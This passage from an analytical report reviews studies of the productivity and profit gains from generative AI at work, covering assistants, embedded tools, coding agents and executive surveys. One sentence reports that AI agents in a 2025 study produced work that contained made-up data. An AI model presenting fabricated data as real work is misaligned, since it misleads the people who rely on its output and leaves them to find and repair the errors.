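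Training may help people find those uses. In the survey by Lazer and colleagues, 83% of AI users with formal training from their employer saved at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of other users. But employers may train the people with the most to gain. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent two hours or more teaching themselves were more satisfied with Copilot, while attending the department's sessions made little difference.

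Workers may gain less from a general assistant on the parts of a job that depend on other people. In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how much they collaborate. Similarly, workers in the Copilot trial spent less time on email but the same amount of time in meetings. A draft written faster may still have to wait for a busy manager to approve it. Johnston and colleagues cite research showing that large gains on a task may only partly carry through to the final output, because later steps still depend on people.

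Workplace trials can also understate the benefit of an assistant, because their comparison groups may already have one. When Microsoft's trial began, ChatGPT had been public for almost a year, and people without Copilot were free to use it. If many of them were already drafting emails in ChatGPT, the 1.3 hours a week measures what Copilot added to general chat, and the saving compared with having no AI would be larger.

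## How much is gained when AI is built into the work process?

Building AI into the work itself can save workers some of the effort of using a general assistant. For example, a suggestion can appear beside each customer's complaint, or a program can rewrite every search. Researchers have measured the effects in customer service, online retail, recruitment and software. Their results range from slight losses to gains far larger than those measured for general assistants. All of them come from models that AI companies have since replaced, some several times.

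### Suggestions for customer-service staff

The best-known study of AI inside a single job is *Generative AI at Work*, by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. It covers about 5,000 customer support workers whose employer added an assistant that followed each chat and suggested replies. Workers got the assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. Problems resolved per hour rose by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, as *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) recounts.

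The assistant was trained on the company's own past chats, and it seems to have passed the habits of the best workers on to newcomers. The most skilled workers gained little. ChatGPT could not have done the same, because it was not trained on examples of how this firm's best staff calm an angry customer or trace a payroll error. Support staff spend most of their shift on this one task, so a 14% gain on the task is nearly a 14% gain on the job. With a general assistant, the two gains are rarely that close.

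These results describe a model from before ChatGPT. The employer also decided who got the assistant first, which leaves some room for other explanations.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. For four weeks in early 2024, 2,895 fairly new support workers saw an extra box with a suggested diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Another 3,045 worked without it. Two of the researchers worked for Alibaba.

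The gains were much smaller than in the American study. Staff with the box identified the customer's problem 7.9% faster, but their chats were only 1.1% shorter, which is about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Customers rated them slightly higher, by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These customers came back with the same problem within three days as often as customers whose staff didn't have the box, so the tool didn't solve more problems.

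One reason for the small effect is that staff often ignored the box, even though it appeared at the right moment. They used a suggestion in about a fifth of chats, and 17.9% of staff never used one. For chats where staff did use one, Ni and colleagues estimate effects about four times as large, with 27.6% less time to identify the problem and 4.1% less time overall.

The box also helped mainly with the opening of the chat. Identifying the problem took 36 of the average chat's 466 seconds, so even an instant diagnosis would have shortened the chat by less than 8%, unless it sped up the rest too.

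The best-rated fifth of staff did worse with the tool. Their customers were less satisfied and came back more often. Alibaba's support workers handle two or three chats at once, and after using a suggestion in one chat, these top-rated workers spent longer in the others before returning to it. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that had been working well. The average result doesn't show this decline. Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone the day after the trial ended.

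### AI as a step in selling and hiring

In both studies, a person still decided what to send. An automated pipeline removes that decision, so the company can see a result without employees having to put the time they save to good use.

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised trials that a large cross-border online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. The trials used models that are now well out of date.

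| Where the retailer added AI | What the comparison group got | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | A message that no service was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Rewriting of search queries | Basic translation | Sales up 2.9% |
| Product descriptions | The existing description, if any | Sales up 2.1% |
| Marketing messages to phones | Messages written by staff | No clear effect on sales |
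| Titles of Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | No clear effect on sales |
| Contesting payment disputes | Outsourced staff | Success rate up 15% |
| Translation in customer-service chats | Help in English only | Satisfaction up 5.2% |

The retailer's own analysts supplied the last two figures and did not report whether they were statistically significant.

The 16.3% figure comes from comparing a chatbot with no help at all. The retailer had been reserving its human staff for people who had already bought something. In further trials, the chatbot alone did about as well as human staff. Shoppers who had the chatbot with a person ready to take over spent 11.5% more than shoppers served only by people, though that estimate is borderline significant. Much of the gain therefore came from offering a service that had been too expensive to provide. A study of time saved would have missed this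 value, because nobody had been doing the work.

The chatbot's 16.3% gain also amounted to only 27 cents per shopper over a two-month trial. Better search added 6.5 cents per shopper over nine days, and nearly every shopper uses search, so its 2.9% gain may well be worth more to the retailer.

Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the tools together added about $5 in sales per consumer a year. If the retailer kept 10% of each sale as profit, it would gain 50 cents per consumer, or $50 million a year from 100 million customers, before paying for the AI. Returns and customer ratings didn't get worse, which is some evidence that the AI wasn't leading people to buy things they didn't want.

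Adverts with the AI's titles got fewer views and clicks. The retailer had used a general model without adapting it to advertising, and Fang and colleagues suspect that the model left out commercially important keywords. The retailer never tested an adapted model against the general one, so this remains a guess, but it fits the view that building a model into a process isn't enough if the model isn't adapted to the business.

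The results could be inflated because managers had picked the uses that looked most promising, one of the researchers worked for the retailer, and two were consultants to it. But the retailer kept using generative AI, with more than 40 uses in 2024 and more than 60 in 2025.

In *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), Jabarian and Henkel tested AI in hiring with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm. The trial covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI outperformed human interviewers in a new field study*, 2025). It randomly assigned applicants to a human recruiter, a voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI, according to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

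Per applicant, AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and retention after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Since job starts and retention rose by nearly the same proportion, a person hired after an AI interview was probably about as likely to last a month as one hired after an interview with a human recruiter. The firm found more suitable people among its applicants. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of those hired. They credit the consistency of the AI interviews, which followed a steadier structure than those of many different recruiters and drew out more of the information that matters for hiring.

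eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* also reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review them. Using AI may still be worthwhile. If a recruiter used to spend 20 minutes on an interview and five on the review, a ten-minute review with no interview saves 15 minutes. A more serious doubt is that applicants in the three groups may have competed for the same jobs. Some of the extra offers could then have replaced offers to people whom humans interviewed, and the firm would gain less by switching everyone to AI.

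AI helped most in customer service by making up for new workers' lack of experience, in retail by answering customers' questions before they bought, and in recruitment by asking applicants a consistent set of questions. It added less, and sometimes did harm, where competent people were already doing the job.

### From code completion to coding agents

Researchers have studied embedded AI longest in software, beginning with code completion, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types. In an early laboratory-style experiment that Fang and colleagues cite, code completion sped up a coding task by 55.8%.

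The gain was smaller in real jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al.) combined randomised trials run in 2022 and 2023 at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Across 4,867 developers, those who used GitHub Copilot completed about 26% more tasks, measured in pull requests, which are bundles of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Less experienced developers gained the most. The 26% estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from about 6% to 46%.

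In the METR trial mentioned earlier, 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects took 19% longer with AI but believed it had sped them up. In early 2025 they listed 246 real tasks, most of which would take an hour or two, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI.

The slowdown doesn't contradict the company trials. METR's developers had worked on the same code for years, and someone who already knows where a bug is may spend longer explaining it to an AI and checking the answer than fixing it themselves. The trial was small, but it compared each person's tasks with and without AI, so differences in skill between people can't explain the result. In the abstract, which the University of Rochester reproduces, METR called it a "snapshot of early-2025 AI capabilities in one relevant setting", so it isn't evidence about the coding agents of late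 2026.

METR tried to update the figure with a new experiment, started in August 2025, that had more developers and newer tools (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026). For developers returning from the original trial, METR estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a range from 38% less time to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more.

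METR regards these estimates as unreliable because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some wouldn't join an experiment that required them to do so. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. For example, if a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time on four and makes no difference to the other six, it saves her 20% of her time overall. If she holds back those four, the experiment will find no saving.

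METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than its first trial had found, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*). A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), found speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the context, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The developers who turned down paid work to avoid losing AI must value it, although METR's first trial suggests they may misjudge how much it speeds them up.

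Without a reliable trial of coding agents, the best evidence comes from comparing companies and developers that adopted them with others that had not. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the agent in Cursor, a code editor, by comparing 24 companies that used Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't. LeadDev reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests when they made the agent their default. Reverts, where programmers undo a faulty change, did not rise significantly. However, reverts reflect only faults that someone notices quickly, and eight companies is a small comparison group. A company that switches to agents may be hiring or reorganising at the same time.

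Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used a far larger sample of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2022 and 2026. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing adopters with apparent non-users in the same week would have been less reliable, because some of those non-users were probably using AI privately.

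The study uses the same measure for three generations of coding tools. Code completion raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the total increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The largest gain came from moving from tools that suggest code to agents that write and edit it.

Releases of finished software rose much less, by 30%, because people still had to review and publish the code. This was well over the 10% gain from code completion alone.

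People may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look better than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same test on coding tools without AI. Commit counts can also mislead, because an agent might save its work in five small steps where a person would have saved it once, raising the count fivefold for the same amount of work. The 30% rise in releases is therefore a better guide to what agents had added by early 2026.

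### Chat and an agent on the same task

None of these studies compares an integrated system with a general chatbot. Most compare having an integrated system with not having one, and the coding studies mostly compare newer tools with older ones. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned staff in a workplace to either a general chatbot or a system connected to their work. The closest evidence comes from Perplexity, an AI company that sells both a conversational product and an agent.

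*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares Perplexity Search, which answers questions in conversation, with Perplexity Computer, which carries out tasks by itself. People tend to send easy questions to a chatbot and big jobs to an agent, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used only pairs of sessions that the same person had opened, one in each product, with nearly the same words (a text similarity score above 0.99 out of 1). This gave them 10,000 pairs from 8,357 people between late February and late May 2026.

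In these pairs, Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. Yang and colleagues estimate that a task took 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, which cut the time by 87% and the cost by 94%. For programming tasks, they estimate 596 minutes with Search and 48 with Computer.

Nobody timed people doing the work, however. According to *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, Yang's own account of the study, the team took the log of what Computer did in each session and set aside the steps that Search could have handled. For every other step, such as editing a file, they assumed how long an experienced person would need to do it by hand. Those assumed times make up most of the 269 minutes. The 36 minutes are Computer's 26 minutes of running time plus an assumed ten minutes of human supervision.

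The result holds even if these assumptions are far off. Computer would lose its time advantage only if the manual steps were about seven times quicker than assumed, or if supervision took about four hours instead of ten minutes. The comparison may even understate the agent's advantage, because a person can do something else while it runs.

A more basic problem is that the method assumes people would otherwise have done everything the agent did. Someone who asks Search which laptop to buy might read two paragraphs and choose a laptop. Given the same question, Computer might build a spreadsheet of forty models, and the study would count the hours a person would need to build it as time saved. The estimate is much more convincing for tasks where the user needed the whole product, such as working code or a finished presentation.

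It also isn't clear why people typed the same request into both products. Some were probably trying out the new one. Others may have turned to Computer because Search hadn't given them what they needed, in which case the pairs would contain unusually many tasks that suit an agent.

The evidence on quality is weaker still. Users showed dissatisfaction after 1.3% of requests to Computer and 2.9% of requests to Search, but the researchers judged this from the user's next message, such as whether it corrected the answer or repeated the request. As PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out, a user who accepts a polished but faulty report counts as satisfied. Three of the four researchers work for Perplexity, which sells Computer as its premium product, and the study includes no competitor. Yang is at Harvard and acknowledges that the early users were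 unusually keen on AI.

Perplexity had less reason to want two of the findings about chat and integration. Only 7.9% of Computer sessions used a connection to an outside service, so the study is mostly about handing over tasks and provides little evidence about deep integration. People who started using Computer also later sent more questions to Search than similar people who hadn't, so the agent seems to have added to their use of chat instead of replacing it.

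*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), an earlier independent study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 48 workers with four agent systems on 16 realistic tasks. The agents finished 88% to 97% faster than people, a speed advantage similar to the one Perplexity found. But their work was worse, and some of it contained made-up data, which Perplexity's method would miss. Workers who used AI for help within their usual way of working were 24.3% more efficient, while those who handed work over to it were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and repair the results.

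The workers chose how to use AI, so some may have given it the tasks that were already going badly. The agents also dated from 2025, and the work of better ones should need less repair. Still, ten minutes of supervision would have been far too little for many of these tasks. Whether an agent beats a chatbot depends heavily on how long it takes to check the agent's work, and neither study measured that for current models.

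*From Review to Reuse* (2026), a small experiment on agent design, comes closer to a controlled comparison. Twenty people reviewed work that an agent had done and then completed a related task. In one condition they wrote a new prompt in a chat window, and in the other they could adapt and rerun a saved workflow. Participants delegated to an agent in both conditions, though, so the experiment compares two ways of steering an agent rather than chat with integration.

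An insurer could measure the gain from integration by randomly giving some claims teams a general chatbot, giving others the same model with access to the claims files, and leaving the rest as they were. It could then compare correctly settled claims per paid hour, accounting for the cost of each system. Both groups would need the same model so that the effect of a better model isn't mistaken for the effect of integration. The insurer would have to assign whole teams, since colleagues share the files and the queue. The likely obstacle is that it would have to pay to build the full system and then keep it from most of its staff for months.

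### Why the percentages can't be ranked

| Study | Data from | Form of use | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 2020–21 | Embedded assistant | Problems resolved per hour | +14% |
| Ni and colleagues | 2024 | Embedded assistant | Length of customer chats | −1.1% |
| Fang and colleagues | 2023–24 | Mostly automated pipelines | Sales | No clear effect to +16.3% |
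| Jabarian and Henkel | 2025 | AI interviewer | Job offers per applicant | +12% |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–23 | Code completion | Completed tasks | +26% |
| METR, first trial | Early 2025 | AI coding tools | Time per task | +19% |
| METR, second trial | From August 2025 | AI coding tools, including agents | Time per task | −18% and −4%, both uncertain |
| Sarkar | 2025 | Coding agent | Merged pull requests | +39% |
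| Demirer and colleagues | 2022–26 | Code completion and agents | Releases | +30% |
| *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* | 2025 | Handing work to AI | Speed of work | 17.7% slower |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | Agent compared with chat | Estimated time per task | −87% |

The percentages in the last column can't be compared directly to judge whether agents bring the largest gains, because some measure cuts in time and others measure rises in output. If a task takes 87% less time, a person can do about seven and a half times as many in a day, a rise of roughly 650%. Cui and colleagues' 26% rise in completed tasks is equivalent to about 21% less time on each. METR's 19% increase in time per task is equivalent to 16% fewer tasks per hour.

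The choice of outcome matters just as much. In Alibaba's trial, the same tool produced speed gains of 1.1%, 4.1%, 7.9% or 27.6% over the same four weeks, depending on whether the measure covers the whole chat or only its opening, and everyone with access or only actual use. A vendor or a sceptic could therefore quote the figure that suits their case without misreporting the trial.

The comparison groups differ too. Fang and colleagues compared a chatbot with a message saying that no one was available, while Perplexity's agent was compared with another AI product. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), which reports a randomised experiment with design tools, cites evidence that the setting, the tool and the design of a trial all substantially change the measured gain.

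Most of these studies also began with work that someone expected AI to do well. The retailer's managers chose promising uses, and recruiters chose a standard interview for an entry-level job. An average across such trials would overstate the gain a company could expect from connecting AI to an arbitrary process. METR's second trial probably understates the gain, because developers held back the tasks they most wanted to do with AI.

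Failures are also less likely to be made public. A company that tests an integrated system and finds no effect has little reason to let outside researchers write about it, and researchers can publish an effect more easily than a null result. If twenty companies tested tools that made no difference, on average one would see an effect that met the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance. Fang and colleagues did report the retailer's disappointments as well as its successes, but their seven trials cover only a small part of what it went on to build.

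Finally, the percentages don't include most of the cost of achieving these gains. An employer can buy a chatbot licence for $30 a month and cancel it if nobody uses it. Alibaba had to train a model on its own service chats and order records before its staff saw any suggestions. A chatbot that produces a 5% gain could therefore be a better investment than an integrated system that produces a 15% gain, at least in a small firm with few workers to spread the cost across.

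## Do companies report returns, and from which kinds of deployment?

Many people who argue that general tools succeed where custom systems fail cite *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA. The team interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. The report's figures support the case for general chat less than they seem to, and they don't support the claim it became famous for, that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail.

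### What the 5% refers to

Challapally and colleagues report that 60% of organisations had evaluated custom or task-specific AI systems, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. More than 80% had explored or tried general tools such as ChatGPT, and about 40% had deployed them.

Out of 100 organisations, sixty look at a custom system, twenty run a pilot and five end up using the system, or one in four of those that ran a pilot. The 95% also includes the forty organisations that never looked at a custom system and the forty that looked but didn't run a pilot, so it isn't the failure rate of pilots.

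The team helped cause the confusion by writing in their summary that 5% of integrated pilots were producing millions in value. Even *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) cites the report as finding that 95% of pilots produce no measurable financial impact.

The figure of one in four pilots reaching production is also unreliable. If the percentages come from the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten ran a pilot and two or three reached production, so two more successes would have raised the rate to nearly one in two. Challapally and colleagues also report that about two thirds of systems built with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about a third of those built in-house. Both rates are above 25%, so the figures must come from different samples or use different definitions.

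A bigger problem with the comparison is that it measures custom systems and general tools differently. Challapally and colleagues counted a custom system as successful only if users or executives credited it with a marked or lasting effect on productivity or profit. For general tools, the 40% is simply the share of organisations reporting deployment. It could therefore include a company whose staff used ChatGPT only for trivial tasks, while the 5% would exclude a company whose claims system worked every day if its managers couldn't point to a gain.

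The team concluded that general tools mostly helped individuals and did little for company profit. Their report is decent evidence that chat is easier to adopt, but not that it earns more. About half of the organisations that tried general tools went on to deploy them, compared with one in twelve of those that evaluated custom systems.

Project NANDA also has an interest in the answer, because it develops infrastructure that would let AI agents find and work with one another. The report attributes failures to systems that don't remember or learn from feedback, and recommends agents that do. The team's interest gives them a reason to present the custom systems of 2025 as lacking something their own project was helping to build, though it doesn't give them a reason to favour general chat.

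### Employees who bring their own chatbot

The same report drew wide attention to shadow use, in which employees use personal AI accounts for work without their employer's approval. About 40% of the companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, but workers at more than 90% reported regularly using personal AI tools for their jobs.

The second figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't show that 90% of workers do this. A firm of 500 people would count even if it had only one regular user. Still, people who open a personal account for work, and sometimes pay for it themselves, must expect it to help.

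One lawyer in the study worked at a firm that had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, yet she kept drafting in ChatGPT because she liked its answers better. Her preference for a general product over a bespoke one illustrates Goedecke's argument. But she said she wouldn't rely on ChatGPT for high-stakes contracts, because it didn't retain information about a client. Her case supports general chat for first drafts and some form of integration for the final contract.

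Shadow use also makes returns harder to measure. If forty employees each save an hour a week using AI accounts that management doesn't know about, the finance director can report in good faith that AI has had no effect, because the firm has no AI purchase to attribute the savings to.

### Fifty-one projects that worked

Pereira and colleagues at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, by contrast, studied only successes. Between August 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed executives and project leaders about 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations. They included only systems that had been in live use for at least three months, could be extended to other teams, and had a quantified benefit.

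One case is a billion-dollar American logistics company that runs refrigerated trailers. Repair shops across the country send it more than 100,000 invoices a year, by email, fax and sometimes telephone, and seven employees processed them full-time. The company built a system that reads each invoice and enters it into the accounts. For the system to work, the company first had to cut a huge collection of overlapping invoice templates down to a few hundred. Experts then checked thousands of the system's outputs and explained its mistakes, on top of their normal jobs, while the company's president asked for progress updates every week.

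When the researchers asked what had been hardest about the 51 projects, 77% of the answers concerned managing change, data quality or redesigning the process. In 61% of the projects, an earlier AI project had failed. At one professional-services firm, the first attempt to use AI in recruitment went wrong because nobody had allowed for bias and managers expected the software to fix a process that they needed to redesign.

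This is useful evidence about what integration takes, but as Pereira and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show how often integration produces returns. The study would leave out any company whose president held the same weekly check-ins but whose system failed, so we can't tell whether the check-ins explain the invoice system's success. The selection rules also required each system to be part of a real workflow, which probably excluded companies that did well by handing out ChatGPT. The 51 cases therefore provide no evidence on whether integration works better than chat.

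Within the sample, the median productivity gain was 71% where AI handled at least 80% of cases alone and people reviewed only the exceptions, compared with 30% where a person approved the AI's work. Agents also had a median gain of 71%, compared with 40% for other highly automated systems. But only about ten projects, a fifth of the sample, used agents. Companies also let AI work alone on tasks that are easy to automate, and a task like resetting passwords may offer larger gains than one like deciding loans, regardless of how much of the work people review.

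Brynjolfsson also co-founded Workhelix, which helps firms identify and measure the benefits of AI, so he has a commercial interest in firms believing that well-managed projects pay off. The interviews relied mostly on participants' accounts of their own projects, and people who have spent a year on a system may overrate it.

### Most executives see little effect so far

Surveys of executives include firms where AI had little effect. The largest, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected their firms over the past three years. In responses collected between November 2025 and January 2026, about 69% of firms were using AI, but 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee.

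The average gain was 0.29% over three years. The researchers calculated this by counting a "small" effect as 2.5% and a "large" one as 7.5%. Executives probably answered "no impact" for effects too small to notice, which would make this estimate too low. If the 89% of firms that reported no impact had each gained half a percent, the average would be about 0.7%, which is still small next to the gains in workplace trials.

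The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times as much. They have forecast their own sales fairly well, but forecasts about AI have been less accurate. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but only 14% in the 2026 survey said it had.

These results describe AI in general, including robots and machine learning. Yotzov and colleagues asked firms which technologies they used, and 41% said they used language models to generate text. A firm could give that answer if it had a few chatbot licences or a system that answers every customer's email, so the survey can't show which of the two had no effect.

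Spending figures suggest that firms usually bought licences. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives around the end of 2025. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, or $357 per employee. That is about $30 per employee a month, roughly the price of a chatbot subscription. Larger firms planned to spend a median of $300,000, or $258 per employee. Subscriptions, services and training made up most of the spending in both groups.

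The median firm has spent little on deep integration, so its executives can't report a return on it. Nine in ten executives see no effect, which shows that cheap, shallow adoption has done little for company results so far. The surveys are much weaker evidence about what happens when a firm rebuilds a process around AI, because few of the surveyed firms have tried it.

The finance executives were more positive when asked directly about productivity. They thought AI had raised output per worker in 2025 by 2.1% at large firms and 1.7% at smaller ones. But Baslandze and colleagues calculated a gain of 0.6% from the same executives' estimates of AI's effect on revenue and employment. Executives may be seeing real improvements that haven't reached sales yet, or they may be too optimistic.

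In the survey, firms that invested in AI reported larger gains than firms that didn't, but spending more added only a little. That would fit if the first inexpensive licences brought much of the benefit, though few firms spent enough to test whether larger investments bring more. Gains also varied with firms' reasons for using AI. Firms that rated developing products as a very important reason had calculated gains about 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025, and so did firms that wanted to reach or serve more customers. Firms that wanted to cut labour costs showed no clear advantage. This is consistent with the online retailer's trials, where the largest effect came from answering shoppers whom nobody had been serving.

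### Which tools go with higher profits

Few surveys report results separately for chatbots and agents, but McKinsey's latest, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), does. It covered 1,719 people in May and June 2026. About 80% of those who used AI at work said it had made them more productive, but only 37% of respondents said it had contributed at all to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of profit). That share hadn't changed in a year, although more organisations were using AI on a large scale.

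Just 6% were "high performers", meaning they credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its value significant. The table shows the share of organisations in each group that had begun to roll out each tool widely.

| Tool | High performers | Other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 77% | 45% |
| Specialised AI tools | 44% | 24% |
| Coding agents | 40% | 20% |
| Other agents | 40% | 15% |

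Whether agents or chatbots better distinguish high performers depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. High performers were 2.7 times as likely as the rest to be scaling other agents and 1.7 times as likely to be scaling chatbots. In percentage points, the gap is widest for chatbots, at 32 points compared with 25 for other agents. Most high performers were scaling chatbots, and most were not scaling either kind of agent, so the survey doesn't support the idea that successful firms have moved past chat.

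There were 92 high performers and 1,429 other respondents, so about 15% of the organisations scaling other agents were high performers, compared with about 10% of those scaling chatbots. Roughly six in seven organisations scaling other agents therefore did not report large profits from AI.

The contrast is sharper for workflow redesign. Nearly three quarters of high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. By the same arithmetic, about one in six organisations that had redesigned workflows was a high performer, compared with about one in fifty of those that hadn't. This is the strongest association with profit in the survey, and it favours deep integration over just buying tools. However, most organisations that had redesigned workflows still weren't high performers, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning them.

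The 5% threshold is also easier to reach for firms with low profits. A company with $1 billion in sales and a 2% profit margin needs $1 million in profit from AI to reach it, while one with the same sales and a 20% margin needs $10 million. A few of the 92 high performers may therefore have qualified with ordinary gains from AI because their profits were low.

Results by department suggest that AI most often saves money in process work. Respondents most often reported lower costs from AI in supply-chain management, service operations and manufacturing. But agents were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Companies may have put agents where they were easiest to install, such as in programming, where the work was already done on a computer. Some of the savings may have come from older kinds of AI, such as software that forecasts demand for spare parts.

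Coding agents can save firms money on software purchases, a benefit that is easy to miss in a question about profit. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the functions itself. A firm that avoids a $40,000 subscription this way saves up to $40,000 minus the cost of building and maintaining the replacement, but it may not record the saving as a return on AI.

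### What official data add

The U.S. Census Bureau's survey is far larger and covers ordinary small businesses. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses about 117,000 responses gathered over the winter of 2025–26, with a response rate of around 10%. Firms reported separately whether they used AI in business functions, such as marketing or IT, and whether their workers used AI in their own tasks. The first is closer to integration and the second to general chat, though neither matches exactly. For example, a marketing department that "uses AI" may only be using a chatbot.

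According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, workers used AI for tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. In some firms, workers used AI even though the firm had not adopted it in any function. This seems similar to shadow use, except that the person reporting for the firm knew about it.

Firms tended to report better commercial performance if they used AI in more functions, used it for more worker tasks, or made more operational investment in it. Chat-like and integration-like use were therefore both associated with better reported performance. Firms that used AI in more functions or invested more in it were also more likely to report that AI had reduced employment. Wider use by workers had no significant link to job cuts once the researchers accounted for the other two measures.

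That difference may help to explain why integration looks more profitable in company accounts. Cutting staff lowers payroll costs straight away, whereas an employee who finishes a report early still draws the same salary. But only 2% of firms reduced headcount. Pereira and colleagues found that headcount reduction was the main outcome in 45% of their 51 projects, but those projects were selected for their success and can differ greatly from the economy as a whole. Both figures can be right, because a company can cut jobs in one department while hiring at least as many people in another.

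### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the gap between McKinsey's 37% and the 11% of executives who reported a productivity effect to Yotzov and colleagues comes from asking different people different questions. Yotzov and colleagues warn in their slides that results depend on the question, the date, the choice of firms and who answers within each firm.

The surveys differ most in the firms they sample. Over a third of McKinsey's respondents who gave their organisation's size worked for one with at least $1 billion in revenue. Most firms in Yotzov and colleagues' sample had ten or more employees, and the median was about 250. The Census Bureau includes businesses with a single employee, which is partly why it finds that 18% of firms use AI, compared with 69% in the executive survey.

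The wording of a question can also change the answer. The Census Bureau used to ask only about AI used in producing goods or services, but in November 2025 it widened the question to any business function, according to the Federal Reserve's (2026) comparison of these surveys. A bakery that wrote its adverts with ChatGPT could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

Respondents also know different things. More than a quarter of the AI users in McKinsey's survey were middle managers or individual contributors, who may not know how AI affected their company's profit. Senior executives see the accounts but may not know about the chatbots on their employees' phones. American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues were more positive than executives about AI's effect on productivity so far.

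Even a well-informed executive can give two surveys opposite answers about the same system. In the invented firm described earlier, an automated pipeline replaced an outside call centre and saved $12,000 a day. Profit rises, so the executive would report a gain to McKinsey. Sales and staff numbers stay the same, so sales per employee is unchanged and the executive would correctly report "no impact" to Yotzov and colleagues.

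A system can also succeed completely at its task and still be too small for a finance director to mention. Suppose the logistics company has $1 billion in sales and pays its seven invoice clerks $60,000 each. If the new system replaced all seven, it would save $420,000 a year, or 0.04% of sales. At a 5% profit margin, the company would need about six such projects to qualify as a McKinsey high performer.

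None of these surveys can separate the effect of integration from the effect of good management. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, and OpenAI's heaviest business users may also have been strong firms beforehand. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 20 are well run. Of those 20, 80% integrate AI, and 50% report higher profits whether or not they integrate it. Of the other 80, 20% integrate AI, and 10% report higher profits whether or not they integrate it. Overall, 30% of the firms that integrate AI report higher profits, compared with 12% of those that don't, even though integration has no effect on profits.

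McKinsey could already follow some firms over time, because 552 people answered its survey in both 2025 and 2026. If organisations that redesigned their workflows between the surveys became more likely to report a profit effect than those that didn't, good management would be a less convincing explanation, since most firms' managers don't change much in a year.

Research on AI investment offers some evidence that the effect is real. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace productivity gains to "organization capital", the lasting knowledge a firm builds by doing its own work. They measured it from workers' job descriptions and found that the gains came from AI-skilled jobs that added to this knowledge. A competitor with the same chatbot licence still couldn't buy the logistics company's corrected invoices or its shorter list of templates. Firms that hire AI specialists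 may also be better managed, so the finding isn't conclusive, but it gives a specific reason why integration could bring higher returns than a subscription.

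## Why do time savings seldom show up in company results?

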